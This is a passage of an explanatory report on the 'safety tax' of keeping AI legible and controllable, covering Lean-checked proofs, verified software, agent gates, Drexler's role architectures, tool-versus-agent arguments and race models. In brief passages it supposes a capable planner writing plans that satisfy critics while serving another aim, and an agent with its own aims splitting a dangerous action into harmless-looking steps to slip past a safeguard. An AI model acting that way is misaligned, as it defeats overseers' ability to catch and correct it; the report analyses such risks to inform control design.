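Axiom Math, an AI company, then had dozens of agents formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, finished in 24 days and that the formal proof is 43.1 million lines long. They found 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record. In one case, a published argument for the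 Unbalanced Group Theorem had a problem, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, takes a different route around it. The checker was stricter than the human referees, which made the proof more reliable.

Formal proof used to carry a very high tax. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took around 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The Fermat proof has 26 times as many lines, although AI-written proofs can be longer than necessary. Hales mentions one about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

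The tax on new mathematics is harder to estimate, because the Fermat and classification agents started from proofs that people had already written. Anthropic reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude find new proofs, because it can test ideas on partial proofs. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that only around 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with any Lean code. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before it had finished some of the formal versions, which suggests that formalizing proofs still takes long enough to matter. The check is also worth having, because a sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers without Lean code.

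### Errors in the checker

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and an outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

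Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival system Isabelle, argues in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean puts too much into its kernel. A larger kernel has more places for bugs and is harder for people to read. Paulson also knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

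A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is sound. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) calls the resulting extra work the "certification tax". This work made the checker too slow for practical use. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude then wrote a different checker, con-leche, and a single proof that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that the set theory the proof relies on is consistent.

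That proof covers every future decision, so con-leche doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main library, in about 100 seconds and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Bugs in the compiler or in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

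### What a proof checker cannot judge

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows a, b and c to be zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet Lean accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, because a correct proof of it would pass every check.

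One safeguard is Comparator, a program that checks proofs. De Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describe how a person first writes a file that contains the statement and leaves gaps for the agent to fill. For example, the agent might have to supply a number greater than 37 and a proof that it is greater. The agent can choose 38 or any other number above 37, but it can't change the question. Comparator confirmed that the agents had proved the version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib.

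The effort this takes people depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, while the statement of the classification relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. That is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove, but a proof wouldn't give the same reassurance about a statement that was accidentally too weak.

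People can also read too much into a paper's having Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result.

A written proof and its formal version can differ too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the two arguments don't correspond. The formal proof still establishes its theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can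 solve. This is a worst-case result, and people can still check a particular translation.

### Verified software

Proof checkers can also decide whether software is safe to use. Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't rule them out, because there are too many possible inputs to test. A 64-megabyte input contains more than 500 million bits, so there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size.

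In a project with Theorem, Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into formal statements and proved them for every input up to a set size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the example of a compiled program with 18,000 instructions, which needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

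Most of the safety tax here is work done before anyone uses the software. A proof about compiled code adds nothing to the program's running time, whereas a gate checks every action while the agent works. The amount of initial work was once prohibitive. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

A proof that a library never crashes doesn't show that its answers are right. Proving that requires a fuller specification of what the software should do. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard for the format, but most software has no such standard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs take less work, the main constraint is writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. Their company sells verification services, but the mathematical cases support their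 argument.

A company could let a coding agent change a library only when the proofs still pass. This rule would block changes that introduce crashes, but allow a useless feature or a payment routine that charges the wrong customer.

### Work without a decisive test

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show the problem for a gate, which is that a program can check that an experiment ran without errors, but judging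 whether it answers the question takes an expert.

Most open-ended tasks have parts that a program can check. In a research project, the program can enforce the budget, confirm that the cited papers exist and recalculate the figures from the data. A person can then decide whether the conclusion follows and whether the result matters.

Leaving that decision to a person may carry no safety tax at present. If experts still judge research better than models do, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected suggest that keeping the experts in charge improves the work. The arrangement would start to carry a tax once models became better judges than the experts, and that point would be hard to identify without a decisive test.

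### Dividing large tasks into roles

Eric Drexler, of the University of Oxford, argues that large tasks already divide into proposing, judging and acting. In his open agency model, people set a goal, several generative models propose plans, and other models criticise and compare them. Agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while others monitor the results. Because building a factory or developing a drug already involves separate planning, management and auditing, Drexler expects that merging these into one opaque process would be expensive and simplify nothing. He makes an exception for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving, where a single agent may be efficient and cause no problems.

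In the follow-up essay *Role Architectures*, Drexler reserves the choice of plan for people and argues that extra roles cost little, because a new role may need only a different prompt and repeated checks use computing time instead of salaries. One objection draws on the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple, general systems have tended to beat elaborately structured ones in machine learning. Drexler replies that the lesson concerns how developers build models rather than how people organise their use, and that one general model can fill every role.

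Neither essay measures the safety tax, and the experimental results are mixed. Kim and Lee lost almost no accuracy when they used one model to solve mathematics problems and another to explain the solutions. But Trident's failures came mostly from mistakes by the planner and the reader, each of which saw only part of the task, and o3-mini solved over a third fewer software problems when a fixed program chose its steps. Dividing the work probably reduces performance only slightly when each role receives everything it needs, but substantially when the division hides information or prevents the agent from changing course.

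In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares raised a deeper objection to Drexler's earlier proposal to divide work among many AI services. He argued that if none of the services is generally intelligent, together they won't be able to do the things that matter most, and that if one of them is, the whole problem of aligning a powerful AI still has to be solved for that service.

Drexler's model avoids the first half of the dilemma because it divides the labour among models that can each be as capable as developers can build. The second half is harder to answer, because a very capable planner might write plans that satisfy the critics while serving some other aim. Drexler relies on independent critics, limited stakes and gradual action to catch this before it does much damage. Developers could also give the planner a formal specification and have a program check each plan against it, as Lean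 does with proofs, but people may not be able to write such a specification for a task like running a company.

Choosing among finished plans also gives people less control than it seems to. Picking one of 16 plans conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about what people want, while a two-page plan contains thousands of bits. A choice among four billion plans would convey only 32 bits. People can have more influence by commenting on drafts and revising the plan as results come in, but the extra time this takes is part of the safety tax.

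### Which estimates transfer, and how to measure the rest

The figures that carry over best describe single steps or general patterns. Overall scores depend too heavily on the mix of tasks.

| Earlier result | Use for open-ended work |
|---|---|
| Additive models have about 20% more error than the best opaque models on tables | Only for predictions within a larger task, such as a customer's risk of default |
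| Small language models with readable circuits need 100–1,000 times the computation | A warning about making the whole agent readable, not a forecast for large models |
| Gates on robots and cars cost a few per cent or less | Only where engineers can define danger precisely |
| The best gates on office agents cost a few tasks in every hundred | The rates of refusal and recovery may transfer, but the total changes with length |
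| Agents with a plan fixed in advance finished about a tenth as many tasks when documents determined the work | The pattern probably transfers, because open-ended work depends on what the agent discovers |
| People who receive better advice than their own judgement still do worse than the adviser | The direction may transfer, but the size depends on the people and the task |
| Proof checkers let agents complete very long tasks | Only for parts of the work that people can state formally |

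To measure the rest, researchers could give one model several hundred projects with no fixed answer, such as finding out why a shop's sales fell and proposing a remedy. The agent would do each project three times, once without a gate, once with a written policy, and once with a person who approves its plans. At least two experts would grade each report without knowing which arrangement produced it. More than one is needed because a small difference between arrangements would mean little if experts disagreed widely.

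If researchers compared only the final results, they would need about 1,560 independent runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in completion rate from 50% to 45%. With 80 runs each, as in Sapien's longer tests, they could reliably detect only drops of about 22 percentage points or more.

Examining individual refusals would take fewer resources. A hundred runs of 100 steps contain 10,000 steps, and a gate that wrongly blocked 1% of them would produce about 100 false denials to study. Reviewers could judge which blocked steps the task had needed and whether the agent found another way. Comparing projects of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps would then show whether the losses compound as the formula predicts or stay confined to a few kinds of task. The researchers would also have to plant some harmful instructions and tempting mistakes, because without dangerous actions to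 block, the test would measure the losses the gate causes but not its safety benefit.

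## When does competition push firms to give up legible control?

A firm has a reason to keep legible control when the safety tax is smaller than the harm the firm itself would suffer without it. Competition raises the tax because a slightly slower or more expensive product can lose customers. Much of the harm from an accident, however, may fall on people outside the firm. The pressure to give up control depends heavily on the design. Requiring a person to approve every action puts a firm at a greater disadvantage as AI gets faster, but a written rule that takes a millisecond to check hardly affects its competitive position.

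### Tools and agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described what he called a tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would calculate the same scores and then drive the route. Karnofsky thought developers could separate the calculation from the action in most software, so even a very capable AI could be limited to giving advice.

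The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that advisory systems will lose to systems that act, partly because waiting for a person slows them down. If a person's part of a process takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1 ÷ h times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. For example, if a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed.

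By the same law, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time as models get faster. Suppose an agent takes nine minutes to prepare an action and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If a new model prepares the action in six seconds, removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast. A firm might then remove the person even if the model alone made more mistakes.

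People may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

A separate economic claim is that customers want results, such as reaching a destination or making a profit, and advice is only a step towards them. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* similarly argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intended.

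Gwern's remaining claim is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a disease appears only when the level of a chemical in the blood exceeds some cut-off between 0 and 1,000. A system that can choose which level to test next can halve the range each time and find the cut-off in about ten tests. A system that learns from randomly chosen patients needs roughly a thousand of them to be as precise. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

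### What the argument leaves open

Gwern points out that an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. The argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also leaves out the harm done while learning and from rare mistakes. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

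One reply is that tools and agents will specialise. In models such as GPT-3.5, learning to predict text took about 99.9% of the computation, and a little further training turned the predictor into a chatbot. If most of a system's intelligence comes from predicting fixed data, a firm can buy that intelligence and add whatever control it prefers. This reply has weakened since 2022, because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning. Eric Drexler went further in his 2019 work on AI services, predicting that narrow tools would win economically.

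A stronger reply is that an agent can act quickly within narrow limits. High-frequency trading firms use highly autonomous systems but tightly restrict what they may do. And many of the "actions" in Gwern's argument about learning, such as choosing training examples or adjusting a model's settings, happen during training. A developer can allow all of these and still control the finished model's access to a bank account.

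The argument about speed is therefore a strong objection to having a person approve every action, but a much weaker one to a rule that a program checks in under a millisecond. The claim about economic value is a stronger objection to gates, because customers pay for finished tasks and a gate that refuses useful actions leaves some unfinished.

### Performance, cost and date

Whether a safety tax matters commercially depends on what a competition rewards. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguished performance (how well a system does its tasks), cost (how much it costs to build and run), and date (how soon developers can create it).

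In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first AI to pass a certain level improves so rapidly that its owner gains control over everyone else. A system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In another scenario, billions of AI agents take over the economy across several decades. A 100-day delay hardly matters there, and the designs with the best combination of performance and cost spread furthest. In a third, rival powers struggle for almost a decade through propaganda and alliances, and the quality of their AI advisers matters much more than the price.

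Legible designs can put a firm at a disadvantage on cost, performance or release date. Weight-sparse transformers cost more to run because they need at least 100 times the usual computation. An office agent may finish fewer tasks because of its gate. Formally verified software may run as fast as any other but arrive later. A firm selling accounting software could accept a month's delay more easily than a firm that expects the first product to take the whole market.

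### Turning extra cost into delay

AI prices fall so quickly that a firm can express a higher running cost as a delay. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. If a legible design costs m times as much to run as an opaque one, the time until it reaches the opaque design's present cost is

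delay in months = 12 × ln(m) ÷ ln(13)

A design that costs twice as much is about three months behind. This matches the 47% quarterly fall in price given in Epoch AI's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach that level, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table applies each rate as if it stayed constant.

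| Cost multiplier | Delay at 13-fold a year | At 75-fold a year | At 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 100 | 22 months | 13 months | 36 months |

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that could run on a home computer were a year or less behind the frontier. A design that costs ten times as much would put a firm about as far behind as those models were. A firm with a one-year lead could run a design that costs 13 times as much and still match its rivals' price for the same performance, but this would use up its lead.

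The conversion assumes that the legible design can reach the required performance, that the multiplier stays the same, and that legible designs get cheaper as fast as opaque ones. Weight-sparse transformers may get cheaper more slowly, because AI chips are built for dense networks. The formula covers only the cost of running a model, so it leaves out the time engineers need to build the legible version.

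The largest uncertainty is whether benchmark prices represent the cost of real work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of how fast these prices fall each year, ranging from 3.23-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. A tenfold cost multiplier would mean a delay of about two years at the slowest rate and four months at the fastest.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the quality-adjusted price of AI services fell by 0.73 log points, or about half, each year. At that rate, the price of a legible agent that cost ten times as much as an illegible one would take more than three years to fall to the illegible agent's current price. But the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. If that continued, the legible agent would never reach that price by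 waiting, so the 11-month estimate suits fixed benchmark questions better than open-ended work.

### The firm's own test

Let T be the yearly safety tax in money, D the expected harm that legible control prevents, and s the share of that harm the firm would bear. A firm that looks only at its own interests keeps legible control if

T < s × D

Society as a whole gains from it whenever T is less than D. The gap lies between the two.

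Suppose legible control costs a firm $2 million a year and eliminates a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. The expected harm prevented is $10 million a year, five times the cost. But if the firm is worth $500 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year. Switching to an opaque design therefore leaves the firm $1.5 million a year better off in expectation, while everyone else bears an extra $9.5 million a year of expected harm.

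The gap is smaller when accidents hurt the people who choose the product. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In such cases the safety tax may be small or even negative. A bank whose agent sends money to the wrong account also has to repair much of the damage itself. The gap is widest when the harm falls on strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack launched by somebody else's agent.

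How a developer chooses safeguards depends on why it adopts them. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that shares safety researchers' concerns but has a competitor close behind. Such a developer adopts the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness they sacrifice. A developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public adopts whatever satisfies them. Its choice still depends on lost usefulness, but also on whether outsiders can understand a demand and verify that the company has met it. This could favour legible components even when they are not the most efficient safeguard, because an auditor can more easily confirm that a written rule is in force than that a neural network is aligned.

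### What race models add

The firm's test treats the tax as fixed, but in a race it also depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

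When nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse ÷ μ. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in those cases the extra risk costs it ε ÷ n. The two balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and it is 80%.

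A low μ means a high safety tax, because safety then sets a team back a lot compared with the differences in capability between teams. Doubling μ to 2 lowers the five-team risk from 80% to 60%, as does halving the enmity. With two teams, doubling μ removes the risk. Knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, or if all teams know each other's as well as their own.

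Jensen and colleagues put the tax into their model explicitly. A firm's odds of avoiding a disaster are

odds = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

where X is the computation spent on safety, p is the performance of its AI, and A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The parameter θ is the safety tax, and performance grows as spending on it to the power β. If a firm doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, they fall by 29%, for example from 9 to 1 down to 6.4 to 1. With θ = 0.5, they rise by 19%.

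This explains one of the model's main results, that cheaper computation makes identical competitors less safe if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Subsidising a firm that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals also often reduces safety. But a large enough subsidy to one firm makes a disaster very unlikely, because that firm can win while spending heavily on safety.

Lowering the tax doesn't always help as much as expected. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues in which firms respond to a safety breakthrough by building riskier and more capable systems. For example, a better gate might halve the accidents per payment but lead a bank to let its agent make twice as many payments unsupervised, leaving the number of accidents unchanged. This response can cancel the whole benefit when firms have been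 limiting performance for safety's sake. It matters least when they already build the most capable systems they can.

Competitors' relative positions also matter. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's study of races between states, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile state close behind the leader may cut corners to get ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race game were also more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment supports the assumption that rivalry changes people's choices, although a company's board may behave differently.

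Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much the fear of losing adds. In this model, N labs share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. A lab accepts a month's delay only if the same delay at every lab would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, about 8.3%. Under a common rule that binds all the labs, no lab gains or loses a lead, and the threshold is r alone, 0.25%. A legible design that delayed development by a month would therefore have to prevent 33 times as much risk to be worth adopting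 in the race as under the common rule.

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if labs race and 6% under the common rule. If only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals slow only partly, and the probability is still 57%.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario and chose κ so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. If the probability of catastrophe is 25% instead, the threshold falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, still about seven times the threshold under the common rule. The race models also assume a large prize for the leader. Where several firms can share a market, as with office software, a lab that arrives a month late loses much less.

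### Opacity as a way to avoid blame

A firm may prefer an opaque system even when a legible one performs just as well. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that organisations can use secrecy about their algorithms to hide bias, inefficiency or a lack of effort. They treat the decision-maker as the public's agent, which in economics means someone who acts for others but may have different aims. Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying disclosure would reveal trade secrets or let people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these concerns are sometimes real but say regulators shouldn't take them at face value.

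This adds a term to the firm's test. If b is the benefit the firm gets from avoiding scrutiny, it keeps legible control only if

T + b < s × D

If b is large enough, the firm chooses the opaque design even when the tax is zero. Legibility can also change s. If a lender's written rule rejects applicants from certain districts, a rejected applicant's lawyer can quote the rule in court, but an applicant rejected by a neural network on the same basis may never learn the reason, and the lender then bears less of the harm.

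Cofone and Strandburg are mainly concerned with deliberate secrecy, which is different from using a model that nobody can understand. A company can keep a simple rule secret, or publish an opaque model's training data and error rate. They propose using patterns of error as a warning sign. If a system makes many more mistakes about one group than another, or far more in one direction, the organisation would have to justify itself or disclose more. They make a legal and theoretical argument, and don't estimate how often firms choose opacity for this reason. But their argument means that a falling safety tax won't by itself lead every firm to adopt legible control.

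### Paying only where the stakes are high

A firm can lower the average tax by using an expensive safeguard only for dangerous actions. If the safeguard multiplies the cost of an action by m and applies to a share f of actions that otherwise cost the same, the total cost rises by

f × (m − 1)

If a safeguard makes an action cost 100 times as much, applying it to 0.1% of actions raises the total cost by 9.9%. When prices fall 13-fold a year, that amounts to a delay of about two weeks. Applying the safeguard to 1% of actions raises the total cost by 99%, a delay of about three months, and applying it to every action means a delay of 22 months.

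The saving depends on how well the firm can pick out the dangerous actions. Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of harmless actions. It flags about 1.1% of all actions, over 90% of which are harmless, and the cost rises by 108%. The 5% of dangerous actions it misses get no extra protection. Hybrid models, which send only some cases to readable rules, have the same weakness.

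Missed cases are a particular problem if somebody is trying to avoid the safeguard. An attacker, or an agent with aims of its own, could split a dangerous action into steps that each look harmless. Making dangerous actions pass through one place is safer, because the firm can guard that channel instead of having to recognise danger wherever it appears. Companies already do this with money by giving a few people access to the bank account and making everyone else send them requests. An AI company could similarly allow any agent to write code but let only a heavily checked one release it.

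A safeguard that raises average cost only slightly can still cause long delays. If every project needs one approval from a person who takes a day to respond, every project takes at least a day longer.

### A tax that changes with capability

The tax also changes as AI improves. A safety tax function describes this by giving the investment in safety, S, that keeps the risk acceptable at each level of investment in capability, C. The tax at that level is

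τ(C) = S(C) ÷ C

Some problems need to be solved only once. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals, and engineers can reuse them at little cost. If S stops growing at 100, the tax falls from 10% when C is 1,000 to 1% when C is 10,000. Other problems grow with the technology, such as computer security, where every new system gives attackers new targets. If S has to grow in proportion to C, the tax never falls.

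Many problems probably combine the two, so the tax rises to a peak while people look for a solution and then settles at a lower level. The tax is higher throughout for people who accept less risk. One conjecture is that the tax for AI will peak when systems are somewhat more intelligent than people, because such systems would be dangerous before researchers had learned to use them for safety work.

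As models improve, the safety tax changes differently for each legible design. The tax on human approval rises as models get faster, because the human step takes up a growing share of the total time (Amdahl's law). The tax on formal proof has fallen sharply, because the same models that made software more complex learned to write the proofs. The tax on a gate could rise or fall. Better agents recover from more refusals, but they also take on longer and less familiar tasks, and somebody has to write new rules for those.

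How much firms would need to cooperate depends on how high the tax peaks and how long the peak lasts. A leader 11 months ahead could pay a tenfold running cost during a short peak by giving up its lead. If no firm had such a lead, competitors would have to agree to accept the tax until it fell. If it never fell, the agreement would have to be permanent.

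## What have firms and regulators done when legible control had a price?

Firms have mostly stopped asking a person to approve every action once that became tedious. They have been slower to give up written limits, at least where engineers could state the danger exactly, as with the temperature of a data centre. Regulators have required reasons for decisions or human oversight more often than models that people can read. Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products, so it shows why particular firms changed course better than it shows how common such changes are.

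### Data-centre cooling

Google cools its servers with pumps, chillers and cooling towers, whose interactions engineers' formulas often miss. In 2016 the company tried using opaque neural networks for advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes networks that learned from past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a building would run. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would stay within operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

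In a live test, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. The building's total overhead, the energy that doesn't reach the computers, fell by 15%, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of that overhead.

Two years later Google let the system control the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators prompted the change. They had learned useful practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the load across more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

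Under direct control, the savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data. The 40% came from switching the recommendations on and off in a test at one site, while the 30% is an average improvement over past performance in energy used per unit of cooling. The two figures therefore don't show whether automation saved more energy than advice. Removing the human step most clearly saved operators' time, but neither account measures how much.

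Google kept several legible controls. Every five minutes the networks choose an action, and the system discards any low-confidence option. It then checks the choice against operator-written limits, and a separate system at the data centre checks it again. Operators can switch to the site's ordinary rules at any time. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gives up some savings but don't say how much, so the safety tax of this restriction is unknown. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

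The tax of leaving everything to conventional control is easier to estimate. If a system saves 30% of the energy the old method used, going back would raise consumption by about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7). *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports smaller savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites run with the building-management company Trane, which means the existing rules used about 10% and 15% more energy than the reinforcement learning system.

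The rules stayed in place there too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agent chose only the targets that the existing controllers followed, and handed control back when it could find no safe action. The buildings met their comfort requirements about as often as before. The survey cautions that these were two field experiments and not a lasting rollout.

Google chose differently for assigning computing jobs to machines, where AlphaEvolve's seven-line rule did well enough for the company to prefer readable code.

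### From written planners to learned ones in cars

Carmakers have moved further from rules than Google's cooling engineers did. In early 2024 Tesla released a version of its driver-assistance software in which a neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. The driver remained responsible for supervising the software.

Other companies have combined learned planners with separate checks. Nvidia said in January 2026 that its system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional safety system alongside the neural network that does most of the driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has described a validation layer in the car that checks the paths proposed by a large learned model. Waymo hasn't published that layer's full logic, so outsiders can't tell how much of it consists of readable rules.

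Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, published its rules in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The minimum safe gap behind another car is

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the time the car behind takes to react. During that time, the car behind might accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than B.

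Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is about 40 metres. If engineers can rely on the rear car to brake at 8 metres per second squared too, the gap falls to 13 metres. Caution therefore takes up road space, and in heavy traffic other cars would keep moving in ahead of a car that always left 40 metres.

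Road data can't yet show how much such checks help or hurt. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have on comparable roads, but that result reflects the whole system, including its sensors, its maps and where the company chooses to operate. Comparing Waymo's record with Tesla's would mix in the effect of having a driver at the wheel. To isolate the value of a rule-based layer, a company would have to publish how often the layer intervened and what would have happened otherwise. The nuPlan simulations made that comparison for a research planner, but not for any product on the road.

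### Credit scoring

American law regulates opaque lending models indirectly. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Congress wrote this duty into the statute in the 1970s, so regulators can change how they interpret and enforce it but can't abolish it. The Act doesn't require a readable model, so a lender can use an opaque one and produce the reasons afterwards, despite the weaknesses of such explanations.

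A stricter law could require simple models. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, worked out when that would be a mistake. In their model, a regulator oversees a lender whose aims differ somewhat from its own. The regulator can either require a score simple enough to read completely, or allow any score and audit a simple summary of it.

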